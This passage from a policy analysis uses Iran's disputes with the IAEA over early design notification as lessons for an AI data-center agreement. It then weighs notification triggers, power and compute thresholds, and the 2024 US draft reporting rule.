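In June 2010, Security Council Resolution 1929 removed most of the remaining doubt about Iran's obligation. It required Iran to comply with its safeguards agreement "fully and without qualification" and named modified Code 3.1. Ford considers the resolution legally unnecessary but notes that it would have bound Iran to the modified code even if Iran had been right until then. Iran rejected the Council's authority and went on applying the old rule.

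### The 2015 deal and the halt of 2021

Iran returned to the modified rule under a political deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which it reached in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions, and the deal took effect in January 2016. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step. On 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether, including modified Code 3.1.

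This time Iran had a new justification, which its mission in Vienna explained in a note published by IRNA as *Iran releases note on Grossi's reports to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024). Iran had accepted the rule as one of the deal's voluntary transparency measures, which went beyond its safeguards agreement. It read two paragraphs of the deal as allowing it to stop carrying out its commitments if the other parties broke theirs, and it considered the American withdrawal and the continuing sanctions to be such a breach.

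The IAEA answered that the deal has no legal effect on Iran's safeguards obligations. If modified Code 3.1 had bound Iran since 2003, the deal only repeated an existing duty, which would remain after the deal ended. This seems right, but the negotiators gave Iran's argument some support by listing the rule among Iran's commitments, which made an existing duty look like a concession. The IAEA's table of those commitments still puts the rule on the same line as the Additional Protocol, which really was voluntary.

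Iran's two explanations are also hard to reconcile. In February 2024 it told the IAEA that the modified rule "is suspended" and that the original version was its legal obligation, but a purely voluntary measure would not need to be suspended.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024) uses stronger terms than the Legal Adviser had, stating that Iran's unilateral decision to stop applying the rule is contrary to Article 39 of the safeguards agreement as well as to the Subsidiary Arrangements. This partly avoids the difficulty of 2009, that a late notice may not breach the agreement itself, because Article 39 is part of the agreement and requires the IAEA's consent to any change in the deadlines.

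Meanwhile, Iran was announcing new reactors. In June 2023 its atomic energy organization published the locations it had chosen for several power reactors and a research reactor. That November the organization's head said that excavation for the main building of the IR-360 reactor would begin within days. The organization's website also reported that construction had started on the Iran Hormoz power plants "by order of the president", a clear sign that the government had authorized it.

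Iran replied that it had provided general information on some of these projects, including Iran Hormoz, and would send the rest "in due time". Under the 180-day rule, that could be many years away. The IAEA repeated its request in July 2024, without result. A month earlier, its Board had called on Iran to implement the modified rule and described it as a legal obligation.

### The Isfahan enrichment plant

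On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations, not modified Code 3.1, which Iran had by then ignored for more than four years. The IAEA believes that Iran ran a small uranium processing plant at one of these locations, Varamin, between 1999 and 2003. Inspectors who took samples there in 2020 found uranium particles that Iran has not explained. The Board's referral of Iran to the Security Council in 2006 had also stemmed from undeclared material.

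The same day, Iran sent the IAEA a letter declaring a fourth enrichment plant. Iran wrote that it "intends to establish" the plant at the site of its Nuclear Reactors Fuel Company in Isfahan, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The design information questionnaire was ready for inspectors to examine at the plant. The IAEA replied at once that it would come the next day to examine the papers and check the building, and Iran agreed.

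On 13 June Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA canceled the visit and had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran by the end of the month. Over the next 17 months, no inspector saw the plant or its design.

It is impossible to tell from Iran's disclosures whether it declared the plant early or late. The phrase "intends to establish" suggests a plan, but the offer to show the papers at the plant suggests that a building, or at least a prepared space, already existed. If so, notice under the modified rule was probably overdue. Under the old rule, the answer depends on when Iran meant to bring in uranium, and it has given no date.

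Repeated attempts to arrange a visit failed. In July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. That September it signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections might resume, but terminated it on 20 November, after the Board passed a resolution demanding full compliance. The vote was 19 in favor and three against, with 12 abstentions (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). China and Russia voted against.

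In February 2026 the IAEA asked again to see the plant. Iran answered that the site had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" and that normal inspections were untenable. The IAEA then offered a compromise in which inspectors would first examine the design papers elsewhere, for example at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization in Tehran, and visit the plant afterwards if possible (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2026). Ten days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. By November Iran had still not taken up the offer.

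The IAEA admits in a confidential report that it does not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (13 November 2026). The name of the company site was evidently not enough to identify a building or a tunnel. In September 2026, four Western powers had complained in a statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that Iran had not given inspectors even the precise location.

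Diplomats told Reuters they believe the plant is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan. A think tank cited by Iran International reached the same conclusion in September 2025 and said the plant did not appear ready to operate. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was probably in those tunnels. Davenport adds that some centrifuges likely survived the bombing, possibly at this plant. If all of this is correct, the one enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen may be next to much of the uranium that concerns them most.

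At the Board's meeting in November 2026, the four powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran replied that nobody could guarantee that inspection results would not help its enemies plan further attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

Inspectors have not seen the plant mainly because of the war. In peacetime, they entered Fordow five weeks after Iran's letter. But the form of the notice made the outcome worse. Iran gave no precise location and kept the design papers at the site, so when the visit did not take place, the IAEA had almost no information about the plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) nevertheless lists it among Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities.

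### Lessons for drafting an AI agreement

One state's dispute with an international agency is limited evidence of what the United States or China would do under an AI agreement. They would be negotiating with each other as equals, and each could respond to a missing notice by withholding its own. But some of the trouble with modified Code 3.1 comes from how the duty was drafted, and a new treaty could avoid it.

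Putting the deadline for early notice in a secondary document made it easy to tighten, but also kept the Legal Adviser from calling a missed deadline a clear breach of the treaty. An AI agreement would need similar flexibility, because a size threshold expressed in chips or megawatts may be out of date within a few years. It would be sensible to put the duty to notify and the event that triggers it in the main text, and the thresholds and forms in an annex. A sentence should state that the annex binds the parties as fully as the treaty does, which would have answered Joyner's argument. When a state accepts the annex or a change to it, it should also confirm that it has completed any steps its own law requires, so that it cannot object four years later, as Iran did, that its parliament never voted.

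An agreement on AI data centers also needs an explicit rule on suspension. Iran's safeguards agreement does not mention suspension, and the IAEA has had to argue from that omission since 2007. A ban would not stop a determined government. Iran's law of July 2025 suspended all cooperation, and the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records the Director General's reply that the agreement cannot be suspended under any circumstances. The reply had little effect. Still, clear wording would spare the other parties years of argument over whether a violation had occurred. The data center agreement should also require any later political deal that mentions the duty to notify to say that the duty already exists and will survive the deal.

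Responding to a breach is more difficult. Iran stopped applying the rule in 2007, and the Security Council took more than three years to order it to comply. Iran returned to the rule only in 2016, in exchange for sanctions relief. An AI agreement could not rely on the Council if the violator were the United States or China, since each can veto its resolutions. A vote in a smaller governing body would also be awkward if the accused state were one of its two most powerful members.

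A modest consequence that needs no vote is probably more realistic. For example, if a party finds a large undeclared data center under construction, the treaty could give it the right to a visit within a fixed number of days. States are unlikely to accept heavy automatic penalties for what might be a late form, but they might accept a visit. Refusing one would then violate the main text of the treaty, just as Iran's refusal at Arak violated the main text of its own agreement.

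The treaty should also specify what makes a notice complete. The Isfahan case suggests that a notice should at least come with exact coordinates and a copy of the design information, and set a date for a first visit. These requirements would not have brought inspectors into Isfahan during a war, but the coordinates would have let the IAEA watch the right building or tunnel entrance by satellite, as it does at Natanz and Fordow. Because the IAEA lacks them, it cannot even check Iran's statement that the plant was attacked.

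## When a data center plan should become notifiable

Every duty to notify needs a triggering event that makes notice due. Under Modified Code 3.1, the trigger is a government's decision to build, but at Fordow it was hard to establish when that decision was made. Commercial data center projects tend to become firm over many months, often without a single date when someone decides to build.

Notification should be triggered by a step in the project that leaves a dated record inspectors can ask to see later. The step should also be expensive to postpone, and most projects that reach it should be ones that go ahead.

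### The steps from a site option to the first chips

A typical project goes through the steps below, though companies often overlap them or change their order. The last column is a rough ranking.

| Step | Dated record | How a builder could delay or disguise it | How often projects die afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option on a site | Private contract | Use a shell company | Very often |
| Request for grid power | Application to a utility | File for several sites, or generate power on site | Very often |
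| Land purchase | Deed or lease | Use a shell company, or buy land years ahead | Often |
| Permit application | Filing with local authorities | Describe the purpose vaguely | Often, until approval |
| Financing | Loan or bond documents | Pay from cash | Sometimes |
| Board approval | Minutes | Approve money in stages, or for many sites at once | Sometimes |
| First equipment contract | Purchase contract and deposit | Buy for several sites at once | Seldom |
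| Ground-breaking | Satellite images, permit records | Give the digging another purpose, or convert an existing building | Seldom |
| Chip order | Purchase contract | Order before choosing a site | Seldom, but the chips may go elsewhere |
| Chip installation | Delivery records | Install them behind closed doors | Almost never |

The early steps make poor triggers because they commit the developer to little. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes holding land in several places as standard practice for the largest cloud companies. Many requests for grid power are just as speculative.

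Board approval is a company's closest equivalent to a government's decision to build, but a board can approve a single budget for ten sites or release the money for one site in four installments. Only the company would know which vote committed it to building, and it could probably make a reasonable case for more than one.

Equipment orders are more informative. Knuhtsen and colleagues, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that most critical electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive, so the largest companies now order it while they are still defining a project. Suppliers of on-site power systems commonly want a deposit of 10 to 15 percent. A developer that has paid one has a strong reason to continue, although it might be able to use the equipment elsewhere.

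Ground-breaking is the first step that outsiders can reliably see. Epoch AI dates it from visible land clearing or local permits. Coarse satellite images are available about every three days, weather permitting, but sharp ones are sporadic, so the date can be somewhat off.

The choice of trigger largely determines how many notices would concern projects that are never built. If public announcements were the trigger, most notices might concern such projects. The research company GlobalData counted 583 projects announced in 2025, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026). By June 2026, 526 of them had not reached execution, and GlobalData rated only 31 of those highly likely to do so. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) shows a smaller shortfall among projects due to open in 2026, with nearly 600 claimed and around 200 likely to open.

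Knuhtsen and colleagues find that most cancellations come at the earliest stages, and they consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and approved permits. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts and is scornful of its competitors, so its confidence should be treated with some caution. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that one competitor, Sightline Climate, estimated in February that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction. SemiAnalysis replied that Sightline had missed much of the construction under way. But a treaty drafter needs to know little more than what both firms agree on, which is that the doubtful capacity is in projects that have not broken ground.

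Local opposition also seems to stop projects mainly at the planning stage. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that 16 American projects ended in the third quarter of 2026 after community pushback. Local governments stopped eleven through formal denials or zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Fortune (2026) reports at least 75 projects in the first quarter, but that figure combines cancellations with delays.

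### Triggers in other treaties

The Euratom Treaty, which governs civil nuclear industry in the European Union, requires companies in listed nuclear industries to tell the European Commission about large investment projects at least three months before they sign the first contracts with suppliers (Articles 41 and 42, European Union, *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016). A company that does the work with its own resources must give notice three months before work begins. Without this second rule, a company could avoid giving notice by acting as its own contractor, as some large cloud companies might.

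Euratom also places the duty directly on the company, and the member state receives the notice only "for information purposes". This avoids a problem that modified Code 3.1 would have with data centers, because a government may not know what a private board has decided. An international inspectorate for AI would probably have no such authority over companies, so the treaty would have to require each state to make its companies report to the government.

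The Euratom rule is good evidence that companies can report projects before they sign contracts. Its purpose is to coordinate investment, and under Article 43 the Commission discusses each project with the company. Hardly anyone has a motive to hide a reactor from that discussion, so the rule provides little evidence about how notification would work with a state that wants to conceal a project, which an AI agreement would have to handle.

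The IAEA's Additional Protocol covers a much longer period. Article 2 requires a state to declare its general plans for developing its nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, once the appropriate authorities have approved them. Updates are due each May and cover the previous calendar year, so a plan approved in January could take 16 months to reach the IAEA. That delay hardly matters for a reactor program, but some data centers would be open by then. A ten-year outlook would still help inspectors plan their budgets, and could supplement notices of individual sites.

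The Chemical Weapons Convention sets different deadlines for different risks. Schedule 1 covers the chemicals most closely linked to weapons. A state that opens certain small facilities for them, such as a medical research laboratory, must declare each one at least 180 days before operations begin, with its location and a detailed technical description, according to the organization that carries out the convention (OPCW, 2020). Because the deadline is counted from the start of operations, a state can legally leave a half-built facility undeclared, as it could under the nuclear rule before 1992.

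The convention relies on annual plans for Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some industrial uses. Under the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a state declares the activities it anticipates at least 60 days before the calendar year begins and can add an activity later with five days' notice. This suits chemical plants, which change their production plans often and may already be known to inspectors, but five days is very little notice for a new building.

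### How much warning each trigger gives

Suppose a company decides to build a data center in month 0, breaks ground in month 6 and installs the first chips in month 18. A notice at the decision gives 18 months of warning before the first chips are installed, compared with 12 months for a notice at ground-breaking.

Under the Euratom rule, the notice date depends on when the builder orders equipment. If the builder needs transformers by month 15 and they take a year to arrive, it must order them by month 3. Notice is then due in month 0, the same day as under the decision rule. The full questionnaire under modified Code 3.1, due 180 days before construction, would also fall on about the day of the decision, so the builder would have no time to prepare it.

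An annual declaration of plans, modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives widely varying amounts of warning. A declaration made 60 days before the new year gives two months' warning if the first chips arrive in early January and about 14 months' if they arrive in late December.

Recent construction times suggest that 12 months from ground-breaking is on the fast side of normal. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) covers seven sites planned for OpenAI's use. At two of them, in Shackelford and Milam counties in Texas, construction began in the third quarter of 2025, and as of April 2026 the first buildings were due to be handed over late that year. That is roughly 12 to 18 months, the range Sightline gives for a typical build. Chips would arrive around the time of handover or later.

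xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis was far quicker. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* describes how the company took over a vacant Electrolux factory and fitted it out as a training cluster. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips, states that the two companies built the facility and the supercomputer in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived. Both numbers come from the builders, who had reason to advertise their speed, and the count may leave out some planning. If training began within the 122 days, the first rack arrived by day 103 at the latest.

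The table compares how much warning there is before the first chips in each case. The figures for the Stargate sites use the example's assumptions about preparation time (six months) and contract timing.

| When notice is due | Example site | Two Stargate sites | Colossus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | 18 months | 18 to 24 months | Up to 3.4 months, plus any planning time |
| 180 days before construction | 18 months | 18 to 24 months | 9 months, on paper |
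| Three months before the first supplier contract | 18 months | 18 to 24 months | 6 months or more, on paper |
| Start of construction | 12 months | 12 to 18 months | Up to 3.4 months |
| 180 days before the first chips | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months, on paper |
| 60 days before the calendar year of opening | 2 to 14 months | 2 to 14 months | Possibly 5 days, as a late addition |
| 14 days before a chip transfer, as in the MIRI draft | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |

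The figures marked "on paper" are deadlines that fall before the work began. A deadline 180 days before day 103, for example, falls 77 days before work on the building started, when xAI may not yet have chosen it. A company in that position could comply only by waiting. A rule meant to provide information would then force a delay, and a government that wanted the site quickly would be tempted to ignore the rule.

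Colossus was unusual, partly because the building already existed. It was also small by today's standards. The local utility expected it to draw up to 150 megawatts, according to Fortune (2024). Others have struggled to build as quickly. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a developer in New Jersey that promised the first 50 megawatts of a new site in four months and took ten or eleven.

Construction is generally getting faster. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, tracked 138 American projects due in 2025 and found that the median construction time had fallen by five months. At one site, Meta began clearing land in late April 2025, had its first structures up eight weeks later, and put chips into large fabric tents before the permanent buildings were ready. A notification rule triggered by a finished building would not have covered those chips.

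Sites take longer to reach full size. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), sites took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt of total power, including some projections. Notice at ground-breaking would therefore give that much warning, and notice at the decision would give more.

Ordinary projects may also need more than the assumed six months of preparation. McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* puts the time between a request for services and the start of construction at 12 to 36 months. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the whole process can take more than four years from the purchase of land. An early trigger therefore adds the most warning for slow projects, where inspectors would have had plenty of time anyway. For a hurried conversion, a notice given when the decision is made may come only days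 or weeks before one given when work starts.

Even so, the additional months are useful while sites are growing so quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a site that opens 18 months after its notice could have about six times the capacity of the largest site operating when the notice arrived. With six months' notice, it could have about 1.8 times the capacity.

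A workable rule would probably combine several events. Notice could be due within a week of whichever comes first: the company's approval of money for the site, its first contract for construction or major equipment there, the approval of a construction permit, or the start of physical work. In the example, a company that obscured the date of its approval would still have to report when it ordered transformers in month 3. If it also hid that order, it could delay notice by about six months at most, because notice would still be due after physical work started, and satellites could check that date.

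For fast projects, the agreement could add a minimum period between the notice and the arrival of the first chips, say 60 days, which is enough time for one visit. If xAI had given notice within a week of starting work at Colossus, the first rack would have arrived up to 96 days later, so a 60-day minimum might not have delayed the project. Companies would object to any waiting period, but they would have a better case against 180 days than against 60.

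### Conversions and expansions

Converting an existing building to an AI data center involves no ground-breaking and sometimes hardly any construction. GlobeSt, citing Epoch AI's data, reported that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to AI in early 2025. Its power was expected to grow from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 megawatts by late 2026.

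Modified Code 3.1 would handle such a case badly because its rule on modifications, in the IAEA's model, refers to changes in information that the state has already provided. Nobody would have declared Prometheus in 2017, when it was an ordinary data center, so there would have been no declaration to change. An AI agreement should require notice of a decision to put AI chips above the threshold into any building, old or new.

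The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (Euratom) No 2587/1999* (1999) explicitly covers conversions and sets separate cost thresholds for them. A cost threshold for data centers would have to include the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a site costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware. If only the building and its electrical equipment counted, a conversion could fall below the threshold because more than two-thirds of its cost would be excluded.

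Expansions can be as fast as conversions. Data Center Frontier reports that xAI doubled Colossus to around 200,000 chips in roughly 92 days. The MIRI draft requires updates to its register only every 90 days, so an expansion that began just after one update could be almost complete before the next. Each new phase should have its own notice, on the same terms as a new site.

The first notice should also give the full planned size, because a builder could otherwise split a large project into phases that each fall below the threshold. The Council's regulation prevents this by counting all direct spending on a project, whenever it occurs. Drafters could copy that rule almost word for word, replacing euros with chips or megawatts.

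It would be safer to attach each notice to a site than to a company, and to record a change of tenant as a correction. OpenAI planned to expand the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts, then dropped the plan. Microsoft later took over an adjacent 900-megawatt project with the same developer, so nearly all of the canceled capacity is still expected. If OpenAI had filed and withdrawn a notice in its own name, other states might have concluded that the site would not expand.

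### Sites under way when the agreement takes effect

Epoch AI projected in April 2026 that five of the seven Stargate sites would not be complete until the fourth quarter of 2028. Together they have 8.1 gigawatts of planned capacity, and all five would still be under construction if an agreement took effect in early 2028.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state 30 days to declare the Schedule 1 facilities it already has. The IAEA's equivalent deadline is 60 days and also covers plants under construction. Either period should be enough for data centers, because their owners know what they are building.

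The nuclear text leaves a small gap for plants that a government has already approved but not started building. Such a plant does not count as existing because construction has not begun. It is a new facility whose notice was due "as soon as" the government decided, and that day has already passed. The natural reading is that notice is due at once, but a reluctant state could argue that the rule does not apply to earlier decisions. The gap matters more for AI because the data centers in this position could amount to a year or more of future construction. One sentence would close it by requiring states to declare within 60 days every project that has already passed any of the triggers.

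Companies might also start building early to escape the rule. They would have little reason to if the rule only required them to provide information and also covered existing sites. But if the agreement treated sites already under construction more leniently, for instance by exempting them from the minimum waiting period or a cap on size, companies would have a strong incentive to break ground before the deadline, even on sites they were unsure about. If ratification took two years, a company could start and finish a typical first building in that time.

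The usual remedy is to set a cut-off date before the text becomes public, such as the day negotiations opened, and count sites started after that date as new. This does not work if a government expects the talks and tells its companies in advance, and it may annoy builders who broke ground for ordinary commercial reasons. A simpler solution is to give existing sites no advantage.

### Whether early plans are too unstable to declare

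Germany objected to modified Code 3.1 on the grounds that the relevant information is hard to identify at the start of a project. This objection is stronger for data centers, whose plans change faster than those of reactors. According to Sightline, more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 ran late. Citing the energy intelligence firm Currence, Patrizio (2026) adds in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that another 10 percent of projects quietly moved their opening dates. A notice filed when the decision to build is made will often turn out to be wrong in some details.

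An early notice can stay largely correct if it gives only basic facts, such as the site's county, purpose and intended user. Those facts did not change for the Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, despite its particularly troubled history. Its developers applied for permits for gas turbines, withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, and then had trouble getting approval for the gas pipeline. Epoch AI expected the site to be complete by late 2028, while SemiAnalysis does not expect even the first power until 2029. An early notice that described the turbines would have been out of date within months.

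A site that opens later than declared does little harm, because inspectors get more time. A site that opens early or turns out much larger than declared is a bigger problem, so corrections reporting either should have the shortest deadlines.

Euratom already has a procedure for correcting notices. A company uses the form in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 1209/2000* (2000) to report the planned dates of the first supplier contracts, the start of construction and commissioning. If the project changes while the company is carrying it out, the company must send another notice under the same conditions. Like the stages of modified Code 3.1, this procedure treats the first notice as provisional, and a data center agreement could do the same without much difficulty.

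A more serious worry is that rivals would misread the notices. Governments tend to assume the worst about each other's plans. In SynMax's figures, the projects that claimed a 2026 opening totaled more than 30 gigawatts, but those likely to open that year totaled only about 10. A state that took all its rival's notices at face value could overestimate the rival's construction threefold and speed up its own in response, in which case the agreement would have increased the suspicion it was meant to reduce.

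Speculative projects are a good reason not to use announcements, land purchases or power requests as triggers. They are a much weaker objection to a trigger based on approved money or signed contracts, because most of them never get that far. Some projects that do would still fail, so each notice could state whether the builder has secured its land, power and permits, and the state should have to report a cancellation as promptly as a new project. A government could still file notices for sites it never meant to build, perhaps as a bluff, but it would first have to spend real money on them.

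## Which sites to declare, what to say about them, and how to check it

A duty to give early notice needs a size threshold as well as a trigger, so that inspectorates don't receive a declaration for every room with a few servers. Most proposals measure size in computing capacity. This is difficult at the planning stage, because a company that has just approved money for a site may not have chosen its chips, and the first ones may not arrive for 18 months. Drafters need a measure that the builder already knows and that corresponds reasonably well to computing capacity.

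### Power, floor area, cost and computing capacity

Electrical power is probably the best measure for deciding which sites to declare. The grid connection, transformers and cooling all depend on it, so a builder has to settle it early. It also limits how many chips can run at the site, whichever model the owner buys. Other states can roughly check it using satellite images, which show cooling units and substations.

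The main weakness of a power threshold is that newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Unless the parties lowered the threshold, clusters with more and more computing capacity would be exempt. Power use also does not distinguish AI sites from other large users, such as aluminum smelters. The duty to notify would have to apply only to buildings designed to house computers, including those whose owners have not yet decided between AI and ordinary computing.

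Floor area is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits in roughly 2,000 square meters. At that density, a 100-megawatt site would need about 20,000 square meters, the size of a large warehouse, and a builder could reduce that area by packing the racks more tightly.

A cost threshold works well as an early trigger because a company knows its budget when it approves the project, and Euratom sets its thresholds this way. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or typically $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. But costs vary with the price a buyer negotiates for its chips, local wages and tax breaks, and a state-owned builder could put almost any figure in its accounts, so other states would find a cost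 threshold hard to check.

An agreement would limit computing capacity, so any other threshold has to correspond to it. A sensible arrangement would use planned power for the first notice and add computing capacity once the owner has ordered chips.

### Converting megawatts into H100-equivalents

Epoch AI uses a chain of simple formulas to get from a site's power to its computing capacity:

IT power = total facility power / peak PUE

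Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Peak PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. Server overhead accounts for the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. IT overhead accounts for computer equipment outside those servers. The two overheads multiply to about 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet-sized server with 72 chips. The last formula divides by the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

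Suppose a large cloud company plans a site with 100 megawatts of total power and expects to fill it with these servers. Each of their B200 chips draws about 1.2 kilowatts and performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The table gives the results for this site and for one ten times larger:

| Step | 100 MW site | 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|
| Divide total power by 1.2 to get IT power | 83 MW | 833 MW |
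| Divide IT power by 2.09 kW (1.2 × 1.74) to get the number of chips | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Multiply by 5 × 10¹⁵ to get operations per second | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Divide by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ to get H100-equivalents | 101,000 | 1.01 million |

The result is about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, close to the 1,180 at Colossus 2. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the smaller site would have about 86,000 H100-equivalents. If its chips also performed no better per megawatt than those at Amazon's New Carlisle site, it would have about 56,000. The capacity of a 100-megawatt cluster can therefore vary by a factor of almost two. If the builder did not specify whether the 100 megawatts was total or IT power, that would add another 20 to 40 percent of uncertainty.

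Drafters can also convert a computing threshold into a power threshold by dividing it by the highest density that a builder could plausibly reach by the time the site opens. At the density of Colossus 2, 50,000 H100-equivalents would need about 42 megawatts of IT power. If chips do twice as much computing per megawatt by the time the site opens, they would need 21 megawatts. A threshold of 20 megawatts would leave a small margin, though the parties would have to review it every year or two.

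### The thresholds in the proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Four contain numerical thresholds, and three of those limit the speed or size of a cluster. The table converts them using the H100's 8-bit speed and about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt of total power, as in the example above.

| Proposal | What happens above the threshold | Threshold | H100-equivalents | Total power |
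|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 16 kW |
| Miotti and colleagues | License required | 10¹⁷ operations per second | 50 | 50 kW |
| Aguirre | License required | 10¹⁸ operations per second | 500 | 0.5 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban | 10¹⁹ operations per second | 5,000 | 5 MW |
| Aguirre | Ban | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,000 | 50 MW |

The proposed thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Baker and colleagues give no exact figure. They define a large cluster as one with the power of thousands of high-end chips, but suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be practical.

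A threshold in operations per second also has to specify the number format, because an H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The 100-megawatt site in the example is at about twice Aguirre's upper limit in 8-bit arithmetic but just below it in 16-bit. Counting in H100-equivalents reduces this problem but does not remove it, because Scher and colleagues define the unit by a chip's 16-bit speed and Epoch AI defines it by 8-bit speed. The two definitions give the same count for H100s but can give different counts for a chip whose 8-bit speed is not twice its 16-bit speed.

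The threshold for notice would have to be well below Aguirre's upper limit, so that inspectors could see which projects were approaching it. If the two were the same, every site large enough to declare would already be illegal.

The lowest thresholds have a different problem. They cover clusters that an owner can put in an existing server room without breaking ground, applying for a grid connection or doing anything else that an inspector would recognize as construction. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents covers three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building, and a single GB200 NVL72 is about eleven times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose the number because private individuals very rarely own that many chips, and because a much higher one would make it easier to combine several unmonitored clusters for a banned training run. It may well be a good limit for a chip register.

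The same is true of somewhat larger clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container, and that a site with 1,000 needs cooling equipment of a kind that hotels and supermarkets also use. They cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceeded 0.1 megawatts. Most of these were probably not AI data centers, but the numbers give some idea of the paperwork a low threshold would create.

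Notice of construction can therefore cover only sites large enough to need construction, probably those above 5 or 10 megawatts. To control smaller clusters, an agreement has to track the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips for larger clusters too, arguing that secret data centers may be hard to detect, that chips are closer to the activity an agreement would regulate, and that few companies make them. It also advises monitoring data centers.

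It also warns that distributed training, which splits one run across several sites, could let clusters of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. An owner might therefore build ten small sites to stay under a threshold that one large site would exceed. The agreement could count all sites with the same owner or budget toward a single total, although a government running a secret program could divide the sites among companies that appeared unrelated.

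### The American draft rule of 2024

The United States once came fairly close to requiring companies to give notice at the planning stage. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that companies report their large training runs and computing clusters, including some they were still planning. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations and any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second between its machines.

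Companies were to report every quarter on anything above these thresholds that they were doing or planned to do within six months. A report due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. After its last reportable activity, a company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

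A quarterly report that looks six months ahead gives between three and six months of warning. If a company planned to acquire a cluster on 15 October, BIS would have learned of it in April. If the date were a day later, the company could have waited until the 15 July report to disclose the plan.

The rule applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, but BIS did not explain when a company starts to develop one, so it is unclear how early in a building's life the report would be due. Suppose construction starts in month 6 and the first chips arrive in month 18. If development begins with construction, the report would be due between months 0 and 3. If the duty applies only when the company gets the chips, the report would be due between months 12 and 15, when the building is well advanced. An AI agreement that borrowed the wording would leave the same one-year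 uncertainty about when reports are due.

BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds at the time. It expected to update the thresholds, and would certainly have had to by now, since New Carlisle alone has about 16 times the draft's threshold for computing capacity.

BIS does not appear to have issued a final version of the rule, which was meant to carry out an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. BIS had already collected similar information through a mandatory survey of AI developers in January 2024, which suggests that companies can supply it, but the quarterly system was never tried. The draft is better evidence of what one government thought it could ask of its own companies than of how well they would have complied.

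### What a notice should contain

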